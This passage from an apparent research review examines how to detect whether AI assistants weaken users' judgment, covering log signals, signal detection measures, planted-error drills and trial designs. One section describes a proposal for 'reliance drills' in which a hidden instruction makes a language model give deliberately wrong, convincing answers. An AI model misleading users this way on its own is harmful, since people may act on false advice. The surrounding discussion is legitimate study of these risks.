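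The researchers also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependency and vulnerability. Signs of treating the assistant as an authority included asking permission for basic decisions ("may I"), and signs of dependency included asking "should I shower or eat first". Conversations with more of these signs generally had more disempowerment potential. But the same AI model rated both from the same transcript, so part of the link may exist because the model's overall assessment of a conversation affected both ratings.

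Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the reported rates are probably somewhat too low. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

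Agreement between the model and human readers shows only that they classify transcripts similarly. Nobody tested the users' judgment before or after the conversations. The definition also doesn't require any loss of ability, since a person could let an assistant make an important decision and still be able to make it alone.

The researchers also examined each conversation without linking it to the user's others. Someone who asks permission to take a shower may have become dependent over months of use, may always have asked other people such questions, or may be in a temporary crisis. A reader can't tell which from one transcript. In most cases of reality distortion potential, the beliefs did grow more elaborate during the conversation, but that isn't evidence of a lasting change in how the person thinks.

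In 0.018% of conversations, users' reports suggested that they had followed the assistant's advice and acted against their own values, often by sending a message they regretted. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the assistant, so the true rate is probably higher.

### Rising rates and higher approval

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

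A shift toward personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within the topics with the highest risk. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. For example, as models made fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people would have had reason to complain about them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the data. Because the collection of conversations changed over time, the trend can't show that any individual's judgment got worse.

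Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential. Approval fell well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that people had acted against their own values, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. High satisfaction is therefore no evidence that a person's judgment is safe, since people who don't notice they have been misled have no reason to rate the conversation badly.

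### Labels for delegation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a complete task, and in a "feedback loop", the user mainly reports back so that Claude can fix the result. Both count as automation. The other three (task iteration, validation and learning) count as augmentation, in which the user stays more involved.

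A rising share of automation does not by itself show that people are giving up their own thinking. The labels describe the exchange, so an expert who can evaluate the result gets the same label as a beginner who can't. The share of conversations with a given label can also change quickly for other reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%, and suggested that users might be able to get more done in a single exchange. Fan cites a 2026 figure of 32.6%. Users are unlikely to have lost a skill and then partly regained it within about a year.

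The student version of the report also had no measure of what the students learned. According to Fan, Anthropic classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as "direct", meaning that the student gave instructions and took the result with little further engagement.

Other measures in the Index cover how well people perform with Claude's help. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had joined at least six months earlier delegated less and were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. This could mean that people learn to use Claude well, but early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded. Anthropic produces such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts (*Economic primitives*, 2026).

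The June 2026 report came closest to linking delegation with an outcome for the same person. Anthropic (2026) matched survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who automated more were about as likely to say so as others. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and do not rule out skill erosion. The matching is still valuable because researchers could give some of those users an unassisted test twice, several months apart, and check whether the session labels predict changes in their scores.

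### How the candidate signals compare

The table lists seven signals that a company could look for in its logs, with the closest comparison that researchers have made for each.

| Signal | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for the solution | Unassisted Othello puzzles in the same session (Li and colleagues) | Lower scores (−0.22); starting ability poorly measured |
| Own attempt first | The same puzzles, using thinking aloud as a stand-in | Higher scores (+0.36); same weakness |
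| Follow-up questions | The same puzzles, using requests for information or clarification | No clear relationship |
| Edits to the assistant's output | No direct test; the nearest is retries in programming practice (Yao) | Fewer retries were part of a pattern with mixed results |
| Time before accepting an answer | No direct test; the nearest is homework time and exam scores in China | Fast, high-scoring homework went with low exam scores |
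| Asking easy questions | Nothing | Unknown |
| Requests for permission | An AI model's ratings of the same conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Part of a pattern that went with more disempowerment potential; no test of the user |

Direct requests for answers have the most support as a sign of weaker later performance, because people in Liu and colleagues' study who said they had mainly asked for answers to fraction problems also did worse alone. Attempting a problem before asking is a promising pattern to look for, but thinking aloud in the conversation is not quite the same, because it includes comments made after the assistant has replied and misses attempts made on paper or in people's heads.

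A user's easy questions would be a useful sign only if researchers had already tested what that user could answer alone. A doctor who asks for the normal range of a common blood test may have forgotten it or may be double-checking.

### When the user sends only one message

Most of these signals depend on a conversation with many turns, but people increasingly use AI agents, which can work for hours after a single instruction. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges, while a typical session that did so in Claude Code, its agent for programming and other computer work, contained a single human message.

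The share of messages in which users think aloud is almost meaningless in very short conversations. With 13 user messages, the share rises by about 8 percentage points if one more of them contains some reasoning. With one message, it can only be 0% or 100%. In the Connect Four study, people sent fewer than three messages on average, which is one reason the researchers required at least five in Othello.

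Requests that count as delegating a complete task can also involve very different amounts of thought. One person may spend an hour working out what a program should do and write a detailed specification, while another types one vague line. People may differ, too, in how many of the changed files they read afterward, but much of that checking takes place in other software and isn't recorded in the conversation.

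Agents also make comparisons over time harder. A person who moves from chat to an agent over six months will seem to ask fewer follow-up questions and delegate more, even if their judgment hasn't changed. Anthropic estimated that about two-thirds of the difference in autonomy between Claude Code and its chat products came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Researchers would therefore need to compare each person's use within one product. They would also need to separate human messages from the agent's own requests, because Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller calls, which the Index labels as distinct tasks.

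Better signals for agents might include how precisely the user defines a good result in the instruction, whether they open the files the agent changed, and whether they stop the agent when it goes wrong. None of the studies described here has compared any of these signals with what the user can do without the agent.

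## Can logs tell justified trust from weakening judgment?

People should accept more of an assistant's answers as the assistant gets better. If a user rejected one answer in nine last year and rejects one in twenty-three now, the change could reflect justified trust, weaker judgment or both. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and usually also what the user would have answered alone, and ordinary interaction logs don't record either.

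Many studies of this problem use questions that call for judgment but have a checkable answer, such as whether a headline is true or a skin lesion needs a biopsy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers have rarely examined how people's reliance develops over time.

### Why acceptance rises with a better assistant

The share of answers that a user accepts depends on the assistant as well as the user:

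*acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − d)*

p is the assistant's accuracy, a is the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and d is the share of its wrong answers that the user catches. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | p | a | d | Acceptance rate | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 88.4% | 100 |
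| Better assistant, same user | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 95.6% | 25 |
| Better assistant, user catches fewer errors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 96.6% | 35 |

The better assistant raises acceptance by 7.2 points even though the user is as careful as before. If the user then becomes much worse at catching errors, acceptance rises by only one more point. Accepting 99% of right answers instead of 98% would have almost the same effect, so we can't use the acceptance rate to tell a serious loss of judgment from a trivial change.

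The less careful user also accepts 35 wrong answers per 1,000, compared with 100 when they were more careful but had the older assistant. Because their assisted performance has improved, neither they nor their employer has an obvious reason to worry, even though their judgment has weakened.

A sensible user should also give less weight to vague doubts as the assistant improves. Suppose a user doubts half of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. With the older assistant, 86% of the answers they doubt are wrong. With the better one, 57% are, so they would often reject a right answer if they rejected every answer they doubted without checking it.

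In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that made errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Surprisingly, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured reliance, not judgment or skill, but it shows that use can change within one session for reasons unrelated to ability.

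Some proposed measures of dependence have the same problem. Di Santi and Florida define a dependency ratio:

*dependency ratio = quality of the AI's work alone ÷ quality of the work that person and AI produce together*

If an AI scores 70 alone and 90 when working with a person, the ratio of the first score to the second is 0.78, which Di Santi and Florida label balanced collaboration. If a new model then scores 85 alone and 95 with the same person, the ratio rises to 0.89, which they label AI-dominated, though the person may be as capable as before. They recommend reading the ratio together with tests of the person working alone.

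Measuring d directly avoids the problem but takes a lot of data. The uncertainty in the estimate is

*standard error = √(d × (1 − d) ÷ number of wrong answers)*

If d is 0.5, estimating it from 100 wrong answers gives a standard error of 0.05. If 5% of answers are wrong, finding 100 wrong ones means checking about 2,000 answers. Comparing 100 wrong answers from an earlier period with 100 from a later one would clearly show a fall in d from 0.5 to 0.3, but not a fall to 0.45.

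### Weight of advice and switching

When an answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure, called weight of advice, which researchers usually calculate as

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a roof repair will cost $4,000, the assistant estimates $6,000, and the homeowner settles on $5,000. The homeowner moved $1,000 toward an estimate that was $2,000 away, so the weight of advice is 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. It would be 0.5 whether the repair really cost $4,000 or $6,000, so it measures how much the advice influenced the homeowner but not whether the advice was accurate.

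For questions with a fixed set of answers, the equivalent measure is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. This measure also doesn't account for who was right, so researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice.

For example, two people each judge 100 claims as true or false, then see an assistant's verdicts. Each disagrees with the assistant on 40 claims, and the assistant is right on 30 of those.

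| Invented figures | Switched after right advice | Switched after wrong advice | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Ben | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Ana and Ben both have a switch fraction of 50%, but Ana usually switches when she should, while Ben is as likely to switch when he shouldn't as when he should. If Ana's figures came to resemble Ben's over a year of use, that would be evidence of weakening judgment, provided the wrong advice had not become harder to recognize.

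Some answers are also more wrong than others. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied this approach to language models' advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. On the admission questions, every wrong option counts as equally wrong. On the estimates, a person who moves to a wrong answer may still have improved, because the assistant's answer was closer to the truth than their own. The same is true of many everyday judgments, such as how long a project will take.

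### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory separates two reasons someone might accept more wrong answers. They may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity), or more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong (a change in bias).

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice. They start from the share of right advice that a person follows and the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The standard formulas convert each share into a z-score, its position on a bell curve, where 50% is 0 and 98% is about 2.05:

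*sensitivity = z(right advice followed) − z(wrong advice followed)*

*bias = −½ × [z(right advice followed) + z(wrong advice followed)]*

A negative bias means the person tends to accept advice, and a positive one means they tend to reject it. In the acceptance example, the formulas give two different accounts of a user who used to catch 50% of wrong answers and now catches 30%.

| Illustrative user | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
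|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Later, if only more willing to accept | 99.5% | 70% | 2.05 | −1.55 |
| Later, if worse at telling them apart | 98% | 70% | 1.53 | −1.29 |

The whole fall in error detection could come from a greater willingness to accept answers, if the user's acceptance rate for right answers also rose from 98% to 99.5%. That difference is small, but right answers are plentiful, which makes it easier to measure.

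Greater willingness to accept an assistant's advice may be justified. Berger and colleagues show that taking more of an AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when the person is more accurate. A researcher would therefore need to compare the change in bias with the change in the assistant's accuracy. If the user became much more accepting while the assistant's accuracy stayed the same, that could be automation complacency.

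A drop in sensitivity is a better warning sign, but sensitivity can also drop when a user's judgment has not changed. As assistants improve, they may stop making obvious mistakes, leaving errors that are harder to spot. Comparisons over time therefore need errors of similar difficulty at each point.

### How well people tell good advice from bad

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, some of them medical specialists. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time, and its errors were real.

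When the AI disagreed with people's own choice, they kept their choice 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. They were mostly rejecting disagreement, whether or not it was justified, so the 80% figure alone would overstate how well they detected the AI's errors.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a very different pattern in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, where they secretly varied whether a chatbot answered reasoning questions correctly. The research covered three experiments with more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants chose when to consult the chatbot. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed right advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Accuracy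 was 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong.

| Calculated from the reported rates | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, after disagreement | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, after opening the chat | 90% | 80% | 0.4 | −1.1 |

People in both sets of data were poor at telling right advice from wrong, but one group mostly rejected advice and the other mostly accepted it. Acceptance rates can therefore differ widely even when sensitivity is similar. The two sensitivity values may match by coincidence, since the tasks differed and Shaw and Nave's figures include questions on which people would have agreed with the chatbot anyway.

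Access to the chatbot also made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident, even after errors. Paying them for each correct answer and giving them feedback changed their overall performance, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. High confidence in a log therefore doesn't show that the user checked the answer.

### Recording the user's own answer first

Unless researchers record a user's answer before the assistant gives advice, they can't know what the advice changed. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that a user who ends up with the same right answer as the assistant may have recognized good advice or may already have agreed. The table shows four of the eight combinations that Raees and Papangelis list.

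| User alone | Assistant | Final answer | Without the first answer, this looks like | With it, one can see that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | The user gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | The user would have been wrong anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified reliance | The user needed the correction |
| Right | Right | Right | Justified reliance | The user needed no help |

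Suppose a user forgets the answers to certain questions, but the assistant answers them all correctly. The user's final answers would look the same as before. Only the first answers, given before seeing the assistant's, would show the loss. They also provide a rough running measure of how well the user performs alone.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded an answer before showing the advice. But according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people over-rely on an AI less often when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Experiments that require a first answer may therefore make people look more careful than they are in daily life. In five of Berger and colleagues' datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, and having already taken a position may be one reason they changed their minds so rarely.

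Over months, the side effects could be larger. Someone who has to answer every question before seeing the assistant's reply is practicing the ability that researchers expect to erode. Trattner counts even a baseline test as practice. People may also type a careless first answer because they know the assistant will give a better one, which would look like declining ability. Asking for a first answer on a small random share of questions would limit the practice and irritation, but researchers would still have to check whether people were trying.

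### Fictional guns in real luggage

Airports have long planted errors in everyday work. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Security screeners press a button if they see a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it was fictional. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of the fictional threats.

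*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these fictional threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The threats appeared in 2.9% of images. To learn how many a screener had to see before the score meant much, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance.

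At first, about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score has consequences for an individual, took at least 357 threats per screener in six months.

The scores also predicted performance in more than 1,100 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. Those whose scores on fictional threats were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a real ability, though the ability here is visual search rather than judgment.

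The airport system also has weaknesses that planted errors in an assistant would probably share:

- Some fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and 34% showed a visual flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Likewise, a planted sentence might stand out because its style differs from the rest of an answer.
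- Detection rates rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether screeners had improved or had come to recognize the stored pictures. In a study of AI users, growing familiarity with planted errors could hide a decline in judgment.
- The airport recorded no usable data on false alarms. Without them, nobody can calculate sensitivity or bias, and a screener who presses the button constantly looks as good as one with sharp eyes.

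According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners tend to miss rare threats because of a shift in how readily they respond, which in signal detection terms is a change in bias rather than a loss of sensitivity.

### Should an assistant mislead its users?

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in the AI systems that organizations already use. The paper compares these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that many companies send to test their staff. In one example, a hidden instruction makes a language model give medical students a convincing but wrong explanation of a heart sound, and students who report the mistake pass the drill.

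Hunter and colleagues define overreliance more narrowly than most researchers do, as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A student who accepts the false explanation but never knew the right one would not meet this definition, so the drill also requires some evidence of what people can do without the AI.

The most serious objection is that someone may act on the planted mistake. If a screener misses a fictional gun, the test has put no real gun in the bag, but a patient who believes a false answer about a medicine may take the wrong dose. Hunter and colleagues suggest running drills on emails that doctors draft with AI and having the system block any email that contains a planted mistake. A company that runs a public chatbot usually can't stop its users from acting on one.

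Hunter and colleagues would never run drills in live nuclear command and control and would let doctors suspend them during emergencies. They warn that drills could make staff anxious, push them toward unmonitored AI tools or teach them to reject good advice. They recommend explaining each drill to the user afterward. Trattner would limit deliberately wrong advice to safe tasks and would not delay a necessary correction to protect a study's results.

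Planted mistakes need to be rare for safety but frequent for measurement. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a mistake in perhaps one email in a thousand. At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would need roughly eight years to see 100 planted mistakes, so these drills could remind doctors to check but could not show whether one doctor's judgment was slipping.

Hunter and colleagues have not tested whether drills work, but they outline a trial with at least 150 medical students that would compare those who face one or two drills with those who face none. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for drills in assistants is based mainly on comparisons with drills that use scam emails or take place in airports.

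### Errors that the assistant makes anyway

Researchers can avoid misleading anyone by studying mistakes the assistant makes on its own. They could randomly sample old conversations, have experts check the answers, and see how users responded to the wrong ones.

The sample has to be random because relying on users' complaints overstates how often they catch errors. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors. The user catches and points out 50, and only 10 of the other 50 are ever discovered. The log then contains 60 known errors, so the user seems to have caught 83% of the errors when the true figure is 50%. The regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations have a similar limitation.

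Researchers may also be unable to tell from a log whether a user accepted an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone who closes the window after getting a wrong answer may have believed it, dismissed it or gone to check it on another website, and the conversation log would be identical in all three cases.

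All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table examined reliance, while six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. The distinction matters because one intervention they describe made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false statements. Counting expressions of doubt in a log would have wrongly suggested that those statements influenced people less.

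Natural errors are also realistic. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The participants identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. The task required something close to judgment, but the result reflects the models' errors together with the difficulty of describing symptoms and understanding replies, so it doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes.

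Researchers also cannot control how hard natural errors are to spot. The mistakes an assistant makes in January may be easier to spot than those its successor makes in June. A partial solution is to save wrong answers from January, remove any personal details, and test users who have not seen them, both in January and six months later. This keeps the errors realistic and the difficulty constant, but users know they are being tested.

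### What an outage measures

An outage suddenly forces users to work without their assistant. Researchers have already used outages to study customer-support workers, who kept some of their productivity gains. For other users, a large drop in output during an outage doesn't necessarily mean they have lost skill.

The drop in output during an outage measures how much the assistant was contributing, which is close to Trattner's Tool-Removal Cost, so it can grow just because the assistant has improved. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare what people produce alone in successive outages. A worker who completes 10 tasks a day during one outage and 7 a day during another a year later may have lost some skill, if the tasks were equally hard.

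Outages are often poor tests for other reasons. Some people postpone difficult work until the service returns, so the tasks they finish in the meantime may be unusually easy. Others switch to a competing assistant, so their work may not be unassisted. If a service fails mostly when demand is high, its users may also be unusually busy during outages. An hour-long outage may mainly show how people cope with an interruption.

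The assistant's own log is of little use here because it stops during an outage. Researchers would need records from another source, such as an employer's case files, that show the quality of each decision as well as the number of tasks completed. A doctor who sees as many patients during an outage as on a normal day might still make worse diagnoses.

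## What study could detect harm over months of use?

Detecting harm over months of use requires a comparison group without an assistant, a test of judgment taken without AI, and enough time for harm to develop. Logs and outages don't show how well people would judge if they had spent the same months without an assistant. None of the studies described so far met all three requirements.

### Six ways to set up the comparison

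The designs below differ mainly in who decides which people use AI, and this determines what a difference in later unassisted scores can prove.

| Design | Comparison | What a difference would show | Main threat | Ethical or practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized access | People who receive an assistant and people who don't | Offering access changes unassisted performance | People ignore their assignment | Public chatbots are hard to avoid for months |
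| Randomized encouragement | People whom researchers urge to use AI and people they don't | Extra use matters, for those who respond to urging | The urging barely changes use | Researchers may be promoting something harmful |
| Randomized interface | The same model, giving answers first or asking for the user's attempt first | The form of help matters | People switch to a less demanding assistant | Without a no-AI group, it can't show whether AI itself does harm |
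| Randomized withdrawal | Existing users who stop and existing users who continue | Stopping changes unassisted performance | The keenest users refuse or quit | People may need the assistant for their work |
| Staggered rollout | Groups that get AI early and groups still waiting | Earlier access matters, if the order is random | People in waiting groups start early on their own | The comparison ends when the last group gets access |
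| Observational panel | Heavy and light users over time | Use and decline go together | People choose how much they use AI | Linking personal logs to test scores threatens privacy |

### Giving people an assistant, or urging them to use one

Randomizing access to an assistant gives the most direct answer, but only if people follow their assignment. Hao (2025) describes a trial that assigned 660 students in introductory science courses to use ChatGPT briefly, in depth or not at all for a quiz. More than half of those assigned to use it did not.

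Dropping those students from the analysis would undo the randomization, because the ones who did use ChatGPT may have been more eager or less prepared. Researchers usually compare everyone they offered the tool with everyone they didn't, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports such an analysis for more than 300 college students studying for microeconomics and neuroscience exams, which tested course knowledge rather than judgment. Students offered ChatGPT's study mode, which guides them instead of just answering, scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience.

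An intention-to-treat result describes the effect of the offer. To estimate the effect of use, researchers can calculate

*effect of use = difference in average scores ÷ difference in the share of people who use AI*

This is valid only if the offer affects scores through use alone, and it applies only to people whose behavior the offer changed.

The same formula applies to studies that randomly encourage some people to use the tool, a design that suits places where researchers can't withhold it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, used this design at a university in Chile whose rules prevented withholding the tool. All of the roughly 300 econometrics students had access to a version of ChatGPT built for their course, and a random third received three emails encouraging them to use it. The emails raised reported use by 11 percentage points and had no detectable effect on midterm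 grades.

That result reveals little about the effect of using the tool. If use changed scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the emails would have changed the average by 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.022 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 32,000 students per group. A lower price may change behavior more than an email does, since people in Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment asked for more help when it cost less.

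Gallegos then randomly sent about half of the students advice on using the tool as a tutor. Their final-exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations. A similar study of harm would be harder to defend ethically, because it would have to encourage the kind of use that researchers are worried about.

### Taking the assistant away from existing users

Social media research offers a model for randomized withdrawal. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 American election. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Everyone had agreed to deactivate and did so for at least a week, so the two groups had similar reasons to join and similar ideas about the study's purpose.

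People who left Facebook for six weeks reported being slightly happier and less depressed or anxious, by 0.06 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues needed 19,857 Facebook users to detect this. According to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025), Facebook's owner invited 10.6 million people, of whom 43,249 (0.4%) agreed to deactivate and completed enrollment. The 19,857 users came from this small group, and the people who didn't enroll may have reacted differently to leaving Facebook.

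Heavy AI users would probably be harder to recruit. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. Half would do it for about $11, but 12% would refuse even $500. The average was $124.50, and frequent users wanted more than infrequent ones. The offers were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the people most exposed to any harm would cost the most to study.

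METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem with experienced software developers. The 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned without it. METR was measuring speed, not skill or judgment, and had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling. But a study of judgment that bans all AI would lose participants for the same reason. Participants would more easily accept a ban limited to certain kinds of question.

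Withdrawal studies also address a narrower question than the other designs. If people who stop using AI improve relative to those who continue, continued use was probably holding them back. If they don't, AI may have done no harm, or the harm may persist after they stop. For example, someone who never learned to weigh evidence won't learn how just by going a month without ChatGPT.

### Rollouts and panels

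An employer that can't train all its staff at once could choose at random which departments get an assistant first. This would avoid a weakness of the Chinese school data, where students chose when to start. But the loss that Strömberg and colleagues found on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size, and few employers would keep departments waiting that long.

Randomizing departments also takes more people than randomizing individuals, because colleagues tend to resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

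*1 + (people per department − 1) × similarity within departments*

where the similarity is a correlation. With 20 people per department and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the study needs nearly twice as many people.

Observational panels are the easiest to run for years, but their results can be misleading. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned the type of conversation and how people communicated with the chatbot. Neither had an overall effect on psychosocial outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because people who were already struggling used it more.

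Researchers cannot assume that panels always exaggerate harm, because when Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the direction of the errors was unpredictable.

### Trattner's four groups

Trattner combines randomized access and a randomized interface in a protocol for testing how people judge claims. Everyone first judges some claims without AI. Researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four kinds of practice:

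- Answer-first AI: the assistant gives its verdict and explanation before the person records a judgment.
- Evidence-first AI: the assistant shows evidence and requires an initial judgment, then reveals the same verdict and explanation.
- Active practice: the person checks similar claims without AI, using the same other resources.
- No additional practice: the person does something unrelated for the same length of time.

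One or two weeks later, all participants judge new claims without AI. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is measured by comparing the AI groups with the active-practice group and with the no-practice group. Comparing the two AI groups with each other tests the effect of the interface.

The new claims can differ from the practice claims to varying degrees. Someone who practiced on health claims might get another health claim with similar evidence, one that requires a different kind of evidence, or a climate claim that requires the same checking strategy. Success on the climate claim would be the best evidence of general judgment.

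Researchers can also measure the Tool-Removal Cost with an extra test between practice and the delayed test, but that test gives participants more practice, which could change their delayed scores. Trattner therefore suggests giving it to only a random part of each group.

Trattner's own study of 552 adults had both AI groups and a practice group, but no group without additional practice. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new health claims. The odds of a correct answer in the evidence-first group were 0.79 times those in the answer-first group (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). Requiring people to commit to a judgment first showed no benefit and may have done slight harm. The study tested judgment, but participants had practiced on only ten claims, so the results can't be used to predict the effect of months of use.

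### Fan's plan to link logs to tests

Fan starts from ordinary use instead of a practice session. Students who use a general-purpose assistant for coursework would consent to share their conversations. They would take tests without AI at the start, soon after the work, and after a delay, as well as a test with new problems on the same topic. Software would label each turn of a conversation by topic and by how the student and the assistant divided the thinking. Researchers could then check whether students who handed over more of the thinking scored lower later than students who had the same starting score but handed over less.

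Fan's two failed pilots led to requirements for future studies. The verb-based labels were unreliable, so researchers must validate their labels first and account for labeling errors when they calculate uncertainty. The data on 181 students couldn't isolate the effect of AI, so researchers must test students under supervision on the topics they discussed with the assistant, and calculate in advance how many students the study needs.

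The linked records can't prove cause, so Fan also proposes an experiment in which the same model gives some students answers and gives others hints, feedback on their attempts, or an evaluation of those attempts. The experiment would include both beginners and more advanced students, since making people do more of the work doesn't always help. In a trial of 329 students that Fan describes, those who received only reflective prompts were much less likely to revise their work than those who received direct suggestions.

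Fan would count the results as evidence of harm if students who delegated more did worse on the delayed tests and on new problems, if larger losses went with more delegation, and if the pattern held at several sites and agreed with the experiment. Students could refuse to take part without academic penalty. Teachers who grade the students would not control the data, and nobody could use the labels for important decisions about an individual.

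Parts of such a study already exist. OpenAI has combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys, according to the MIT Media Lab. In Estonia, OpenAI and its research partners are studying a system that links anonymized conversations to tests before, during and after access. The system can include measures of critical thinking, and the project involves nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

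The Estonian project is the closest to Fan's plan, but it may reveal little about ordinary chatbots. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, the students' app behaves very differently from the commercial ChatGPT. A good result therefore wouldn't show that the commercial version is harmless. OpenAI also plans to deliver the tests through ChatGPT, so someone would have to make sure students don't get help from it.

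### How many people a study needs

The following calculation is illustrative. It assumes two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

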